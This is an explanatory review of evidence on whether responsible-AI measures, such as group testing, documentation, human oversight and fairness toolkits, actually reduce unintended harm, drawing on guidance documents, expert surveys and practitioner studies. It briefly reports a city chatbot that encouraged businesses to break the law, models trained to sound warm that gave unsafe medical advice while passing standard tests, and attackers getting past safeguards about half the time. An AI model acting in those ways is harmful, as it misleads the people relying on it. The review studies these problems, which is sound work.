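# Evidence for measures that reduce unintended harms from AI systems

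## Lifecycle measures, unintended harms and what counts as evidence

An artificial intelligence (AI) system uses input data to infer predictions, recommendations, content or decisions. Hospitals use such systems to select patients for treatment, police forces to match faces, and city governments to answer questions from the public. Some of these systems have unintentionally harmed people. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) mention three men in the United States whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty face recognition, and a New York City chatbot that encouraged businesses to break the law. Governments, companies and researchers have responded by publishing recommendations, known as responsible-AI guidance, on how to build and run AI systems without causing harm. Much of this guidance asks for action at every stage of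 a system's life, but there is much less research on whether those actions work.

In this section, a measure is an action to prevent or reduce harm, such as testing a model separately on men and women, and a metric is a number used to assess a system, such as its error rate. Unintended harm is damage to people that neither the developer nor the user meant to cause, so it excludes fraud committed with a cloned voice. Writers often split harm into two kinds, as *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) does. Allocative harm is an improper distribution of resources according to group membership, as when a lender's model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than it should. Representational harm reinforces a group's low standing, as when a search engine shows advertisements about criminal records mainly beside African American names. Unintended harm also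 includes cases that neither term quite covers, such as a patient who goes untreated because of a wrong prediction that had nothing to do with any group.

### The lifecycle of one system

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages from deciding what a system is for, through data, training, testing and release, to monitoring and retirement. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists much the same stages and adds that they often repeat and need not come in order. For example, a team that finds a fault in testing may have to go back and collect new data.

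For example, a hospital network runs a programme of extra care in which nurses telephone and visit people with chronic illnesses. There are far fewer places than patients, so the network wants a model to rank patients by need.

At the planning stage, which comes first, guidance usually recommends goal clarification, which means stating what the system is for, what it should predict, and whether AI suits the task at all. Hospital databases record patients' past spending but not their need for care, so a developer may train a model to predict spending instead. Spending is then a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Patients who are ill but seldom see a doctor have low spending, so the model will overlook them. One commercial algorithm for choosing patients in effect required Black patients to be sicker than White patients to qualify, as Chin, Afsar-Manesh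 and colleagues (2023) recall in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*. Guidance also recommends stakeholder involvement at this stage, which means consulting or sharing decisions with the people who will use, oversee or be affected by the system. A nurse, for example, may know that patients miss appointments because the bus does not run. Some teams add an impact assessment, a structured written account of whom the system could harm and how.

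The next stage is data collection. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) traces different harms to different stages, and it links this one to poor coverage of some part of the population. Data from a smartphone app, for instance, will contain few older or poorer people. Even a perfectly representative sample can include too few people from a group that makes up 5% of patients. The usual measures to prevent poor predictions for such groups are to compare the data with the population the programme serves, collect more where there are gaps, and record where the data came from.

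A team building a model may fit one formula to everybody. Suresh and Guttag warn that this goes wrong when the same sign means different things in different groups. Their example is medicine, where the same condition can appear and progress differently in women and men. Including clinicians on the team and checking the model's fit for each group are meant to catch this problem.

In testing, the team checks error rates for each group. If it follows the guidance, it also carries out external validation, which means testing the model on data from a different place or time than the data it was built on. A model that ranks patients well in Boston may rank them badly in Indianapolis. *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risk, recommends that the people who check a model should not be the people who built it.

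Two more measures apply at release. The first is documentation, meaning written records about a dataset or model, such as a "model card" that sets out intended uses and limits. It should stop another department from using the ranking to decide, say, whom to discharge. The second is human oversight. A nurse who reviews the list might move up a very sick patient whom the model ranked near the bottom, unless automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, leads the nurse to accept the ranking. The network should keep monitoring the algorithm after release, because a ranking that was sound at launch can become less accurate as the patients change, without anyone noticing. Chin and colleagues want health systems to track the algorithm's performance, compare outcomes between advantaged and disadvantaged patients, and update or withdraw the algorithm when it goes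 wrong.

### From recommendation to reduced harm

All of this is plausible, but a published recommendation protects patients only if every later step succeeds. A team must adopt the measure and carry it out as its designers intended, doing so must change the system or the way people use it, and that change must reduce harm.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, call a chain of this sort a theory of change. In their example of dataset documentation, teams will train models only on data that suit the task if the people who assemble a dataset record its relevant features and practitioners (people who design, build, test or manage AI systems for a living) read the record before they choose the data. This chain can fail if the person documenting the dataset doesn't see which features matter, or if the practitioner has no other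 dataset to use.

Medicine has more experience with chains like this. *Implementation outcomes of evidence-based quality improvement for depression*, an evaluation of a programme in clinics for US veterans, required that staff adopt a practice, that it reach a large share of the patients, that staff carry it out faithfully, that it improve health, and that it outlast the research money. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist, a set of safety checks for operating teams, shows how much results can depend on faithful use. *Evaluation of a countrywide implementation*, a study from Madagascar, cites early results in which six basic safety steps went from being done 33% of the time to 66%, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 17% to 11%. But *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus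 and colleagues, 2014), based on interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, found that teams went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not. It also notes that studies of the checklist's impact conflict.

Suppose 1,000 projects would each lead to the same kind of harm if nothing changed, and a standards body recommends a measure against it to all of them.

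| Step | Share of the projects still in play | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| The team adopts the measure | 60% | 600 |
| The team does it properly | 50% | 300 |
| Doing it changes the design | 30% | 90 |
| The change removes the harm | 50% | 45 |

So 45 projects in 1,000, or 4.5%, benefit, although no single step looks hopeless. A survey of whether teams had adopted the measure would show 60% adoption, which sounds like success. If everyone in an experiment used the measure properly, 30% of designs would change and 15% of projects would benefit, more than three times the rate outside the laboratory. Persuading every team to adopt it would raise the share of projects that benefit to only 7.5%. In a trial that recommended the measure to 50 teams, about two would benefit on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

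The multiplication is valid only if each percentage describes the projects that passed the previous step. Multiplying an adoption rate from a survey of banks by a success rate from an experiment on students does not produce a meaningful estimate. The calculation also leaves out damage that the measure itself might do. Kuehnert and colleagues worry that untested tools give organisations a false sense of assurance.

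Most researchers observe only one or two of these links. Berman and colleagues read 37 publications that discussed evaluations of 27 responsible-AI tools, a category that ranges from checklists to software for testing fairness. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Kuehnert and colleagues looked at 226 tools and found that only 82 had any evidence of a usability or effectiveness check, even counting hypothetical case studies as evidence.

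### Why a better metric is not yet less harm

Researchers who cannot observe harm usually study an intermediate outcome instead, such as greater awareness, adoption of a measure, or a better metric. Collecting data on these outcomes takes little time or money, and the results can help rule out measures that don't work. If documentation is supposed to work by being read and nobody reads it, researchers can conclude that it isn't working without waiting for harm data. Inferring less harm from a better metric is much less safe.

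Two patients in the hospital network might be equally ill, but one received $8,000 of care last year and the other received $5,000 because they live far from a clinic. A model that predicts spending with perfect accuracy will rank the second patient lower. The team could work for a year to improve the model's accuracy and end up reproducing this unfairness more exactly.

Suresh and Guttag describe a hypothetical case in which the same measure works for one model and fails for another. An engineer finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, collects more pictures of women, and performance on women improves. A colleague whose model rates job candidates sees that it seldom picks women and also collects many more examples of women, but the results don't change. The smile detector had lacked data, whereas the hiring model had learned from skewed human ratings, so more ratings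 from the same source added more of the same skew. Collecting more representative data is therefore hard to grade as a measure in general, because its effect depends on where the harm comes from.

A metric's effects also depend on the people who use it. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child-abuse hotline where call workers made different decisions from the same algorithmic output, so decisions could be unfair even when the score was fair. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that organisations can oversimplify or game their metrics, and that risks in real use may differ from those in a laboratory. (The agency is now revising the framework.) Galinkin concludes that fairness metrics rarely relieve all the harm a system does.

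### Kinds of evidence

Expert opinion is the most common basis for guidance. The principles of Chin and colleagues are a careful example. US health agencies recruited a panel of nine people, who heard from specialists at a two-day public meeting and then took comments on a draft from patients and the public. The panel relied more on these views because there was little published research. Experts can explain why a measure should work and spot obvious gaps, but they generally haven't observed projects both with and without it. Some proposals rest on analogy. Galinkin, for example, recommends design review and threat modelling (listing the ways a system could be attacked) because both help to reduce exploitable bugs in ordinary software. That is a reason to try them on AI, but it isn't evidence that they catch a bad proxy label.

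Practitioner studies ask people about the work they do. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 of these studies, of which 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments. Interviews are good for finding out why a team skipped a measure. Their typical weakness is that they rely on self-reports, and people forget things or describe their employer's habits too favorably. People can also believe in fairness testing but never find time for it, and Deng and colleagues found many studies in which awareness was ahead of daily practice. Berman and colleagues point out that researchers who recruit through acquaintances tend to get participants who are unusually keen on responsible AI, and so may overestimate how well a tool works.

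In a comparison with guidance, researchers check a company's documents or conduct against a list of recommendations. This avoids some of the flattering self-description found in interviews, but outsiders may learn little from a published policy about what engineers do day to day. At best, the comparison gives a rate of adoption, which can be high even when the work isn't done, as with the surgical teams who ticked boxes for checks they had not made.

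Only a controlled experiment is designed to isolate cause, which it does through random assignment. Imagine 100 teams, half of them well funded, and a checklist that has no effect. Harm follows 10% of the well-funded teams' projects and 30% of the others. Suppose 40 of the well-funded teams adopt the checklist, but only 10 of the poorer teams do. Among the 50 adopters, harm follows 4 well-funded projects and 3 poorly funded ones, or 14% in all. Among the 50 non-adopters, the figures are 1 and 12, or 26%, so the checklist appears to cut harm by almost half even though it does nothing. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when another factor, here funding, influences both who adopts the measure and how things turn out. If a coin toss decides which teams get the checklist, funding will tend to be balanced across the two groups, as will skill, enthusiasm and factors nobody thought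 to record. Chance can still leave the groups uneven, especially small ones, but researchers can calculate how big a difference chance alone would plausibly produce.

Even with random assignment, results may not hold for a reluctant team if all the participants volunteered because they already favoured the measure. The tasks also tend to be artificial. Berman and colleagues describe tool evaluations in which participants worked alone on well-worn public datasets, such as US census records from 1994, whereas real development is a group activity with managers and deadlines. A data scientist who finds a flaw during an experiment can simply report it, but at work may have to persuade a superior to delay a launch.

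Observing systems in use is the most direct way to study harm. Researchers might follow patients at hospitals that monitor their models and at hospitals that do not. This comparison is fully exposed to confounding, since hospitals that monitor may also have more nurses. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing changes in outcomes instead of levels. If missed cases fall by 10 per 1,000 patients where monitoring began and by 6 per 1,000 over the same months elsewhere, they attribute the difference of 4 per 1,000 to monitoring. This is sound only if missed cases would have changed by the same amount in both groups without monitoring, which nobody can check directly.

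A case report describes one system's failure or near miss. It can show that a harm is possible, and often how it came about, in more detail than any survey. Its weakness is hindsight, because an investigator who knows that the ranking failed will look for a skipped step, nearly always find one, and be tempted to conclude that the step would have saved the patients. Testing that conclusion would also require evidence from projects that skipped the same step and hurt nobody, and few people write case reports about those.

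## What guidance documents and expert surveys recommend, and on what basis

Official guidance on building AI systems comes mainly from four sources. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes two voluntary documents, the AI Risk Management Framework and an accompanying playbook of suggested actions. The OECD Recommendation, also voluntary, sets out principles for governments and developers. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI work, and a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies. The EU AI Act is a law that entered into force in 2024, and its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers.

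NIST and the EU go into the most detail, and they ask for much the same things.

| Stage | NIST framework and playbook | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | State the purpose and setting, consult affected communities, and decide whether to go ahead | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights; some organisations that use a system must assess its effect on rights first |
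| Data | Compare the people in the data with the people the system will serve | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias |
| Testing | Test separately by race, age, region and so on; set acceptable limits; involve people who did not build the system | Test against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance |
| Release | Record the test data, the metrics, and any risks that nobody measured | Supply technical documentation and instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it |
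| After release | Track errors and incidents, and compare performance before and after release | Keep logs, monitor the system and report serious incidents |

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the same stages through requirements for management. An organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds, but it decides how accurate or fair a system has to be. A certificate therefore shows that a company has a process for managing harm, but not that its systems cause less harm. The OECD, in briefer guidance, asks developers to manage risk at every stage and to keep records that let others trace how a system reached its results.

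### What the recommendations rest on

The guidance documents rest mostly on agreement among experts and officials. NIST held workshops and invited comments on drafts, national standards bodies negotiated ISO/IEC 42001, and governments adopted the OECD Recommendation after preparatory work by an expert group. The preamble to the EU AI Act refers to ethical principles that a group of experts drew up for the European Commission in 2019. Such consultation helps produce rules that organisations will accept, but none of these documents sets out, for each measure, studies of whether it reduces harm.

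The NIST playbook comes closest to giving a basis for its recommendations, because it lists references under each one. Its section on testing, *Measure*, recommends independent testers and cites references that include US Federal Reserve guidance for banks, an engineering standard's definition of independent verification, and a paper called "Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning". The first two support independent testing only by analogy with banking and engineering. The paper is closer to a warning, as its title suggests. None of the references compares projects that had separate testers with projects that didn't.

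The playbook has better evidence for testing by group. It cites *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that commercial software for classifying faces as male or female made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. This is direct evidence that testing by group can reveal a gap that an overall error rate hides. It doesn't show whether developers then close the gap, or whether fewer people are harmed when they do.

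NIST acknowledges that it does not know how well its framework works. Its *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) leaves evaluation to future work and encourages organisations to check periodically whether they have become better at managing risk. In its plans for later versions, NIST said it would develop evaluation methods with specialists in programme evaluation. In its playbook, NIST also tells organisations to check whether their metrics, documentation tools and channels for outside feedback are effective. This advice is sensible, but few organisations can follow it alone. For example, a company that launches ten systems a year learns almost nothing if its harmful failures fall from two to one, because chance often produces a change that small.

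Academic reviews of the guidance have not supplied the missing evidence. In *Toward Effective AI Governance*, Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025) examined nine earlier reviews. They found frequent references to the EU AI Act and the NIST framework but few concrete mechanisms, and they concluded that the recommended practices still need empirical validation. Yet some of the nine reviews present AI governance committees as an effective practice. This can happen when reviewers collect recommendations, because committees look better established each time another author recommends them, even if nobody has studied what they achieve. Ribeiro and colleagues did a quick review, in which one researcher screened 55 papers from two computing databases, so they could easily have missed stronger studies from fields such as medicine.

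### Tools for following the guidance

Researchers and companies have produced many checklists, templates and software packages to help teams carry out this advice. The review of 226 such tools by Kuehnert and colleagues is the best account of which stages and which people they serve.

The reviewers searched Google Scholar and Scopus for combinations of terms such as "responsible AI" and "AI auditing" and took the top 100 results for each. This produced 1,313 unique papers, including five earlier reviews whose tools they also considered. Removing papers on other subjects, such as the use of AI to audit company accounts, left 416. The reviewers then dropped works that offered only principles, did not make clear who should act or at what stage, or were too narrow, such as those that suited only one type of model. Two reviewers independently labelled a sample and agreed closely on the stages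 and roles.

Among the 82 tools with any evidence that their usability or effectiveness was checked, about 49 address choosing and fitting a statistical model and 44 address processing data. Only about 14 address the earliest stage, deciding whether AI suits the problem at all. About 19 address deployment and 22 monitoring. The gap between intended users is even larger, with 64 tools for developers and only eight for the communities a system affects. Just one, a Microsoft exercise called Community Jury, gives those communities a part in the earliest stage. A hospital network would find many more tools for debugging its patient-ranking model than for deciding whether to predict spending in the first place.

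Kuehnert and colleagues assign each tool to the stage it is about, which may not be the stage at which people use it. A model card, for example, counts under statistical modelling even though a buyer reads it after release. They also count only published tools, and companies may rely on private ones. They accept hypothetical examples as evidence, so model cards pass because the original paper worked through two, although later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy can lead people to overlook other harms. But they looked only at each tool's own documentation, so a good independent trial published later would not count. The true share of tools with some evidence is probably a little above their 36%, but the share with evidence from real projects must be well below it.

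### Nearly 800 metrics

Guidance also asks teams to measure things, and there is no shortage of ways to do so. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 metrics from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. Each metric was supposed to assess whether a system respects an ethical principle. Almost half concerned fairness, while seven principles, including dignity and sustainability, shared about a tenth of the total. Some 57% of the metrics assess the model and 43% its output. Only 25% look at how people interact with the output, and 16% at the data. (The figures overlap because one metric can cover several parts of a system.)

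The researchers borrow an idea from safety engineering to connect these numbers to harm. If the property that a metric tracks moves outside safe limits, the system is in a hazardous state, which can lead to harm. Demographic parity, for instance, compares how often a model gives each group a favourable decision. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another. The gap is 10 percentage points, the hazard is an unequal distribution of loans, and the harm is that people who could have repaid a loan don't get one.

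To act on the number, the lender has to know how large a gap is too large, and Rismani and colleagues found little guidance on such thresholds. US employment regulators have one, the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender would pass, since 50 is 83% of 60. But the rule is a rough screen for possible discrimination in hiring, and it doesn't establish how large a gap has to be before it harms people.

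People may also act on a model's output unevenly, as on the child-abuse hotline. If loan officers overrule refusals more often for the favoured group, the gap between the shares of each group that actually receive loans could be 20 points instead of 10. A metric that covered the officers' decisions would show this, but about seven in eight fairness metrics assess the model or its output.

Tests of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, have similar gaps. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) found many tests for bias and offensive language but few for privacy or for failures that arise when a model operates other software. Standard tests can also miss harmful changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10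 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests.

### What expert surveys can establish

Where there are few studies, researchers can ask experts instead. One careful method is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, read each other's anonymous reasons between rounds, and can change their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

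The experts in the study judged how likely and how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over five years, who was most exposed, and who was most responsible for dealing with it. They considered measures only by comparing a future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are with one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. The experts expected less severe harm from all 24 risks in the second future, typically by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For AI with dangerous capabilities, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe (more than a million deaths, for example, or losses above $100 billion) was about 22% in the first future and 12% in the second.

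That drop does not show the effect of any particular measure. The researchers deliberately left the efforts vague because they feared that details such as a budget would anchor people's answers, so one expert might have imagined outside audits and another a ban on certain systems. The drop also follows almost automatically from the question, since it would be odd to assume sensible efforts to reduce a risk and then predict no reduction. Saeri and colleagues add that the largest risks may have fallen furthest because they had the most room to fall.

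The study is more useful for deciding who should act. The experts thought that users and the public were the most exposed, while the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it were the most responsible. If they are right, it is a mistake to rely mainly on warnings to users. The experts' priorities were less stable. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns from the whole list, but twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity.

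*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), an earlier survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, did ask about measures. They approached 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. It asked about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what these companies should do. About 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, restrictions on use, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

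The wide agreement between company staff and outsiders was a useful finding in 2023. But agreement that companies should adopt a practice does not show how much good it would do, and approval of all 50 practices is little help to a company that can adopt only five. Nearly half of those invited did not reply, and those who did may be unusually keen on safety practices.

Unlike weather forecasters, experts who recommend an audit rarely find out whether they were right. If 50 specialists have all read the same three papers, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those papers.

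The same caution applies to lists of measures. A database from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their collaborators contains 831 measures, which they call "mitigations", drawn from 13 documents and sorted by type. A developer can use it to find options or notice an omission, but it lists measures that people have proposed, whether or not anyone has tested them.

### Uncertainty about current safeguards

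The *International AI Safety Report*, one of the most authoritative summaries of the evidence on general-purpose AI, judged the overall effectiveness of safeguards uncertain in a November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). Models and the ways people use them change quickly, which makes it hard to test a safeguard under realistic conditions, and researchers lack shared metrics for comparing safeguards. The update also cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risk. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

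In the full report of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues again found limited evidence that risk management works in practice. They said that without more incident reporting and monitoring, it is hard to tell how well companies' practices reduce risk, or even how consistently companies apply them. They also thought it was too early to judge the effects of recent laws, including the EU AI Act.

The clearest numbers in these reports concern deliberate attacks, because testers can attack a model hundreds of times and count the successes. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers who had ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. Unintended harm is harder to reproduce in a test, since a tester can check whether a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine but can't as easily check whether a worried parent would believe it.

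No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several. If three safeguards each miss 20% of failures and work independently, only 0.8% of failures (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will get past all three. This is a good argument for using measures that are individually weak, but it depends heavily on their independence. If a hospital's bias test, outside audit and monitoring system all use past spending as the true measure of need, they will probably miss the same patients, and the combined miss rate could be close to 20%.

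### Whether to act before the evidence is in

Governments that act early may impose measures that are useless or even harmful, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (*Science*, 2025) that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and track harms once systems are in use.

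Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argue that the existing evidence is skewed, because companies control much of it and researchers find it easier to study harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. A government that demands strong proof for every rule will therefore tend to neglect harms that are diffuse or new.

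Supporters of evidence-based policy can reply that Bommasani and colleagues are not advising governments to wait, since governments could carry out most of their proposals now. They can add that acting on a hunch also does harm, because a useless legal requirement takes up time a team could have spent better, reassures people who should be worried, and may take years to repeal. Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that governments shouldn't demand a high standard of proof for rules whose purpose is to produce it. They list 15 such regulatory goals that they think should come first.

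Both sides want governments to collect more information now, but they disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies do. The tobacco comparison is strong when a company denies that a harm exists, as cigarette makers did, but weaker as a guide to whether a particular measure works. In 1965, for example, a health minister could be sure that smoking killed people without knowing whether a warning on the packet would make anyone quit.

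The standard of proof should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Requiring hospitals to report serious errors by their AI systems is fairly cheap, easy to reverse and informative even if it prevents nothing. Letting a hospital drop its nurses' review of the patient list once the model has passed an impact assessment is much riskier, because patients lose a protection if the assessment doesn't work. A government can still test a measure after deciding to adopt it. If it wants 200 hospitals to monitor their models but can inspect only 100 in the first year, it could draw lots to decide which go first, then compare their patients with those at the hospitals still waiting.

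## What AI practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Practitioners know which checks their teams ran, which they dropped, and what happened when somebody asked for more time. They are less likely to know whether a measure prevented harm, because most of them never meet the people their systems affect.

### The review of 161 studies

The August 2026 review of industry practice by Deng and colleagues is the fullest account of what practitioners report. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched four computer science databases for terms such as "fairness", "harm" and "interview". They also checked the first 300 results of each query in broader databases such as PubMed, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 that included participants from industry.

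The reviewers left out studies that covered only public-sector developers, academics or end users, so the review is of little use to a city government that builds its own chatbot. They also excluded case studies without human participants and papers that built or tested a tool without asking anyone about it. These exclusions make sense in a review of what practitioners do and think, but they mean that the reviewers didn't look for every kind of evidence on whether measures work. The shortage of such evidence in their 161 papers therefore doesn't prove that none exists elsewhere.

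The 106 papers that used interviews had an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and some papers combined methods. Only three papers involved questioning people as they worked, and only two included a controlled experiment. The review therefore relies almost entirely on what practitioners told researchers.

The reviewers contradict themselves on the share of studies with US participants, giving about 80% in one place and 38% in another. The lower figure looks like a mislabelled count of where the studies' authors worked. The participants were still mostly Western, since only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft. All nine had previously published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are partly summarising their own work.

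### What practitioners say has improved

Practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies more often described these as priorities for their organisation. The best evidence Deng and colleagues cite is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice rules out the possibility that the later interviews reached people who were already more interested in AI ethics. Most of the other comparisons can't rule this out, because they compare a recent survey with an older one that had different participants.

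Companies have also created dedicated jobs and routines. Developers in the early studies often discovered biases by chance or after a public complaint, whereas many of those interviewed since 2023 described established procedures for fairness testing. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. Fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate fairness metrics and adjust models to improve them, have also become more common. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of packages such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AIF360, but participants in more recent studies say they use them to audit products.

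Some of this change may come from who was available to interview. For example, a recent study of fairness testing by Smith and colleagues found that many AI fairness specialists had built dedicated testing procedures, roughly as one would expect. As companies hire more specialists, researchers can interview more of them, and the average interview will describe more fairness testing even if ordinary developers do no more than before. Still, some of the growth is probably real, because these specialist jobs are themselves new and so many studies report growing adoption.

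### How developers rate fairness practices

In *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025) asked developers how often each of 28 practices from the research literature is used, how much it improves fairness, and how much effort it takes. The practices included interviewing people about what fairness should require, balancing the training data between groups, and analysing a model's results after release. Developers answered on five-point scales from "very low" to "very high".

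Rating all 28 practices would have taken too long, so the researchers split them between three questionnaires. They received 246 responses and discarded 91, mostly from people who said they had no experience of machine learning engineering. That left 155 responses, or about 50 for each practice. The number of respondents may be smaller, because anyone could fill in more than one questionnaire. An algorithm then grouped practices with similar patterns of ratings.

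Voria and colleagues conclude that developers consider early-stage practices the most impactful, but their detailed results support this only loosely. The group of practices with the most consistently high ratings includes four early ones, among them interviewing people about fairness requirements and searching the training data for signs of discrimination. But it also includes two late ones, adjusting a model's outputs after training and designing validation to detect discrimination. A safer conclusion is that developers thought well of practices at most stages.

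The practices developers used most were not always the ones they rated highest for impact. The four most used all concern data preparation, and one of them, balancing the data, was in the lowest of the three groups for impact. Interviewing people about requirements was in the group with consistently high impact ratings, but it was not among the four most used, and it was one of the three practices that developers thought took the most effort. This suggests that developers choose measures partly because they fit easily into the work, even when they believe another measure would do more good.

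These impact ratings are developers' opinions; the study did not test whether any practice made a model fairer or reduced harm to people. None of the 28 practices ended up in a low-impact group, but the scale covered only positive impact, so developers could not report that a practice made things worse. Agreement was also weaker than the group names imply. For two practices in the "high" group, the researchers report 17 "high" ratings each, from about a third of the people who rated them.

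The questionnaire described each practice and gave an example of how it would apply to COMPAS, a US system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. This meant respondents could rate a technique they had only just learned about. They answered "I have no idea" only 4% to 5% of the time, which Voria and colleagues take as a sign that most of them knew the practices. It may also mean that people guessed, especially since more than 120 of the papers in the review by Deng and colleagues report that practitioners lack the expertise for this work.

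### Whether toolkits broaden or narrow attention

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) investigated whether toolkits lead developers to look for gaps between groups that they would otherwise have missed, and whether toolkits also persuade them that fairness is whatever the toolkit calculates. The researchers asked 30 practitioners to build a model and analysed how the practitioners described their work. The researchers compared different participants with each other and also compared the same participant's work under different conditions.

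The researchers found that the effects could be good or bad, depending heavily on the practitioner's background and employer. Describing the bad effects in this study, Deng and colleagues write that many participants ran every metric in the toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

A developer who chooses a fairness metric after seeing the results can make an unfair model look good, and a toolkit with more metrics gives them more chances to do so. Suppose an unfair model has a 20% chance of looking acceptable on any one metric. With ten metrics and independent results, the chance that it looks acceptable on at least one is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real fairness metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

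Well-meaning practitioners also misuse toolkits. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports that some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex. This often fails because a model can pick up much the same information from other columns, such as occupation.

There are many harms that a toolkit can't calculate. The hospital network, for example, couldn't use the software to find out that it should predict need instead of spending. For *Harmful Impacts of ML*, Balayn and Gadiraju (2025) interviewed 30 developers about this wider range of problems, including badly framed tasks, unsuitable datasets and the energy that models consume. They found misconceptions, questionable practices and no common standard for what developers worried about or did. The researchers recruited people who were easy to reach,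 so the interviews can't show how common each misconception is. But the variation among these 30 people is enough to show that a manager who tells a team to "consider harms" shouldn't assume that everyone will consider the same ones.

### Whether the measures practitioners value work

Practitioners, like the experts who write guidance, seldom see how people fare both with and without a measure. A developer on the hospital project might balance the training data, see the gap in error rates shrink in testing, and move on to another project. If the model still overlooks patients who live far from a clinic, those patients are unlikely to complain, because they don't know a model ranked them. Deng and colleagues found that companies hear about users' problems mainly through customer support and ordinary product research, which are seldom designed to detect unfairness or other harms. The developer's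 belief that balancing worked would then rest on a test metric and a plausible argument.

Practitioners can value a measure that other research gives reason to doubt. Several developers interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) thought a company could safely release a biased model if a person could overrule it. The researchers found this troubling because earlier studies had documented automation bias. One interviewee shared the worry and was working with designers to make the model's uncertainty more obvious. Some of the others thought users needed no such help, and apparently none of them had tested the safeguard they were relying on.

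Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues. If 200 of 1,000 developers are enthusiastic about fairness testing, and 10% of them agree to an interview but only 1% of the other 800 do, researchers will speak to 20 enthusiasts and 8 others. Enthusiasts will make up 71% of the interviewees but only 20% of the developers. Real surveys could easily have a similar bias. Voria and colleagues, for example, told potential respondents that their survey was about fairness. They paid $7 for each valid response to reduce this kind of bias, but payment may also attract people who know little about the subject.

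Repeating the study doesn't solve this problem. If 50 research teams recruited in the same way, they would all find that about 71% of developers were enthusiastic, and a reviewer might mistake their agreement for strong evidence. Practitioners may also agree because they have read the same guidance and attended the same training. The studies also have researchers in common. Balayn, for instance, is an author of the toolkit study, the interviews about wider harms and the review of 161 papers, so these three sources are not independent.

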